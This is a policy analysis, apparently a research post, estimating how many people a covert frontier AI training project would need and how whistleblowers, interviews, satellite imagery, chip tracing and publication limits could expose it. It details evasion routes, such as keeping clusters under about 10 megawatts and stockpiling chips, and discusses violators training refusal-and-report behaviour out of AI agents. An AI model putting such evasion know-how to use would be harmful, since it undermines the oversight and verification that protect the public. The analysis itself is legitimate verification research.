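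A team that starts from open weights may need more people if it has a larger cluster. With enough chips to continue pretraining, as Cursor did, it takes on the data work and distributed-training code that it could otherwise skip. By the same rules, it would need 19 people: seven specialists, two for cover and ten for data and tasks. That is almost as many as pretraining from scratch would take.

If the frontier has stopped advancing, a project can try to pass it by using a known recipe with more computing power, which takes far fewer people than finding new methods. The low estimate of 30 people comes from applying the survey's rate to Cursor's team, and a team that size would probably gain a lead in only one area, such as programming.

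Any team can download an open-weight teacher model and distill from it. Without a teacher, it would take about 22 people to write even a small set of examples by hand.

Using outside suppliers reduces the developer's own headcount more than the total number of people involved, as it did at Arcee. A covert project that couldn't risk using suppliers would need staff with the same skills, or would have to make do with public data.

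### People who know but do not train

A project with 20 training staff would be almost impossible to find only if few other people knew about it, those who knew kept quiet, and nothing else gave it away.

Other people have to know about the project. Political leaders or company directors approve it, and someone funds it. Security officers vet and watch the staff. Someone buys the chips, builds the data hall and keeps the servers running.

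Technicians can repair a cluster's servers without knowing what it is training, but under an agreement that limited cluster size, seeing the hardware could be enough to expose the project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities, so anyone who saw 2,000 GPUs in an undeclared building would be seeing a violation.

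Keeping one technician and one guard on duty around the clock takes about ten people, five for each post. Leaders, funders, security officers and buyers might add another 15, though that number is a guess. About 45 people would then know of a project with 20 training staff, and about 30 would know of one with five, so cutting the training staff by three-quarters would remove only a third of the possible witnesses.

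A state could limit the number of extra people by using a military data centre whose staff already have security clearance. The draft agreement makes this easier because it allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated checks there. A private company would find it harder, since it would have to hide the chips from its own finance department and landlord.

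### Would any of them talk?

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be best at finding covert projects. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a violator could keep the group small and watch it closely.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) has the best available data on whistleblowers. It covers a random sample of cases between 1978 and 2020, drawn from public lists of well-known cases. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and at least 87 per cent appeared to have moral reasons, often mixed with others. Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats.

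These cases are weak evidence about a team of 20. The median organisation had about 38,000 employees, and the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded. Nobody knows how many others saw wrongdoing and said nothing, so the study cannot be used to estimate the chance that any one person will report it.

It does show that people doing secret government work don't always stay silent. A fifth of the cases came from the intelligence industry, and three of the 30 concerned the US National Security Agency. Those employees had presumably passed the same kind of vetting a covert AI project would use.

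But whistleblowers might not alert inspectors in time. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation. In a covert state project, an internal complaint would warn the people in charge. Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end lasted a median of about three years. A team with 2,000 H100s could finish a run like V4 Pro's in less than five months, before a typical whistleblower had told anyone outside.

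The witnesses would still know about the project after the run finished, though. A state that broke an agreement to get a model would presumably want to use and improve it, which would take years and bring in more people.

Money and protection could persuade more of them to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Scher notes that it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 and suggests a similar programme for AI. A treaty body would need another source of funds, because a state caught cheating might never pay a fine. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more to someone living under the government they were reporting.

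Interviews might catch people who would never volunteer information. Inspectors could question researchers separately and compare their accounts, but five people can rehearse a story more easily than 500. Scher suggests funding research into better lie detection, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend it because governments could abuse the technology.

Intelligence agencies can investigate a project without its cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A small team gives an agency fewer people to recruit and fewer phones to intercept, but one recruit would probably reveal most of the project, because the members of a team of five would know about each other's work.

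### Specialists who disappear

A small team needs very skilled people, who are rare enough that others would notice their absence. The draft agreement estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. It cites David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research laboratory, who was asked in 2025 how many people he would trust to develop a frontier model with "a giant dollar amount of compute" and said fewer than 150.

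Inspectors could keep track of a group that size. The draft proposes interviewing people who used to work on restricted research and checking where they are employed. In a similar arrangement after the Cold War, the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

Recruiting would also be risky for the project. Scher suggests sting operations in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project. Researchers who knew of such operations would have reason to report any secret offer, because it might be a test.

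A government can explain a specialist's departure by inventing a plausible job, and AI researchers change employers often enough that one departure means little. The government could also use people who had never worked at a leading laboratory and were on nobody's list. That project would need a larger team or have more failed runs, so it would lose part of the advantage of being small.

Agents may weaken this kind of monitoring over time. If a model can supply the judgement that Luan's 150 people have, a project could do without them. Experiments so far suggest that agents lack judgement more than anything else, but those results are already several months old.

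### Traces left by chips

Even if no one talks, the project still needs chips. Two thousand H100s draw about 2 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* reports on an experimental program that looked for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Above that size, a data centre usually has tall cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. At about a megawatt, it uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

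The cluster in the worked example is therefore too small to find reliably from above. A team that trained faster would be easier to see, because finishing a run like V4 Pro's in a month would take about 9,000 H100s, and a facility of that size draws roughly 9 megawatts.

Purchases leave records too. At the draft agreement's price of half a million dollars for 16 H100s, the chips alone for a cluster of 2,000 cost a little over $60 million. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or some $270,000 each. That would buy only eight or nine H100s at the draft agreement's price, so outsiders can evidently trace quite small purchases.

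Indictments and press investigations miss many smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The documented cases account for just under 300,000, less than half the median.

A violator could also set chips aside before an agreement begins. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, that two cooperating governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips in *How to Catch a GPU* would be about 300,000, enough for 150 clusters of 2,000.

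The AI Futures Project worries less about the missing chips because it expects a covert project to fall behind for lack of computing power. Its proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July, would slow AI research to delay superintelligence until 2040. If the declared developers keep improving their models with far more chips, a hidden project with a tiny share of the world's computing power would probably trail them. The argument is weaker for a complete halt, because a hidden project would then only have to match existing models, and 2,000 chips may be enough for that.

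Chips still limit what the project can do next. A team that wants to pass the frontier has to test its ideas in large runs, which gives it good reason to build a bigger, more visible cluster. Early experiments would be much harder to detect. Many can be started on about eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

### AI agents as witnesses

AI agents let a project have fewer human witnesses, which Scher thinks makes verification harder in some ways and easier in others. Copies of a model are much harder to find than human researchers, and once a model can do the research itself, a covert project needs only chips. But people have fewer legal and moral objections to closely monitoring an AI system than to closely monitoring a person.

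Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar point about weapons, which AI systems might one day develop "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". Baker and colleagues still expect a project to need managers and data-centre staff. By the rough count above, those two groups come to 25 people, not counting anyone who trains the model.

An agent that runs on a provider's computers leaves the same kind of records as distillation, so it might also be a source of evidence. Scher suggests that providers could extend their existing automatic filters for forbidden requests to cover restricted AI research. He thinks this would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filters cover all of a provider's traffic would be much harder.

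Baker and colleagues mention that an agreement could require developers to train every AI system that does engineering work to refuse to help with a violation and to try to report it. These "AI whistleblowers" would replace some of the human ones. A violator could train the behaviour out, but Baker and colleagues point out that somebody would have to do that work and could report it.

Training AI agents to refuse or report covert model development would not be a strong obstacle for the teams described here. A covert team needs post-training skills anyway, so removing a refusal would add little work and perhaps no new people. The open-weight models already in circulation have not been trained this way, and an agent on a cluster with no internet connection could not send a report. The approach would work best for closed models, where provider records already serve much of the same purpose.

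An agent that reported customers to an inspectorate would also sometimes raise false alarms, and companies doing permitted research might stop trusting it with their code.

### Raising the number of people needed

If small teams are hard to find, governments could try to prevent them from training such models by limiting the publication of weights, recipes, or both. The estimates give a rough idea of what each limit would achieve.

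A ban on new open weights would work slowly, because the models already published would remain available. If the ban began a year before a halt, the best open weights would be 16 to 20 months behind the frontier when development stopped, instead of four to eight. They would no longer count as near-frontier, and a covert team might have to pretrain its own model, which would raise the middle estimate of team size from 12 people to 20.

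Eight more training staff is a small gain for such a strict rule. The ban would do more against violators who have neither 2,000 GPUs nor anyone who has led a large run. They may be unable to pretrain a model at all.

Limits on recipes could add far more people to the team. A team that had no published design, settings or methods to copy would have to do the research itself, which moves the middle estimate from 20 towards 200. The draft agreement would forbid its parties to publish or teach prohibited research. Scher suggests that inspectors review papers before publication and that laboratories guard their algorithms and training environments more closely. He expects this to delay a covert project at first but not to give lasting assurance. Recipes already published would remain available, so the team would need 200 people only if it wanted to go well beyond them.

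Both limits would do the most harm to people who have done nothing wrong. Arcee could not have trained Trinity without published designs, and the university groups that tested agents on post-training needed open models. If such work stopped, companies that keep their models private would have fewer competitors, and outsiders would find it harder to check those companies' claims.

The law is another obstacle. American law treats nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, even if that person has no connection with the government. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people, because AI research is much more widely known than bomb design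 was.

The downsides stated in the draft include lost benefits from better AI and some risk of authoritarian abuse. Scher warns that governments could use verification as an excuse for political repression or for suppressing legitimate research. A limit imposed only by the United States would also achieve little, since most of the strongest open weights come from Chinese developers.

Paying experienced researchers to do permitted work, as the International Science and Technology Center did, restricts freedom less and also makes it harder for a project to recruit specialists. Without them, the project needs more people or more attempts. Such payments would not stop a state that already employs specialists.

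Secrecy would also remove some of the evidence inspectors use. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects published scientific papers to look for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher suggests doing the same for AI. If the whole field stopped publishing, inspectors could no longer notice that one well-known researcher had gone quiet.
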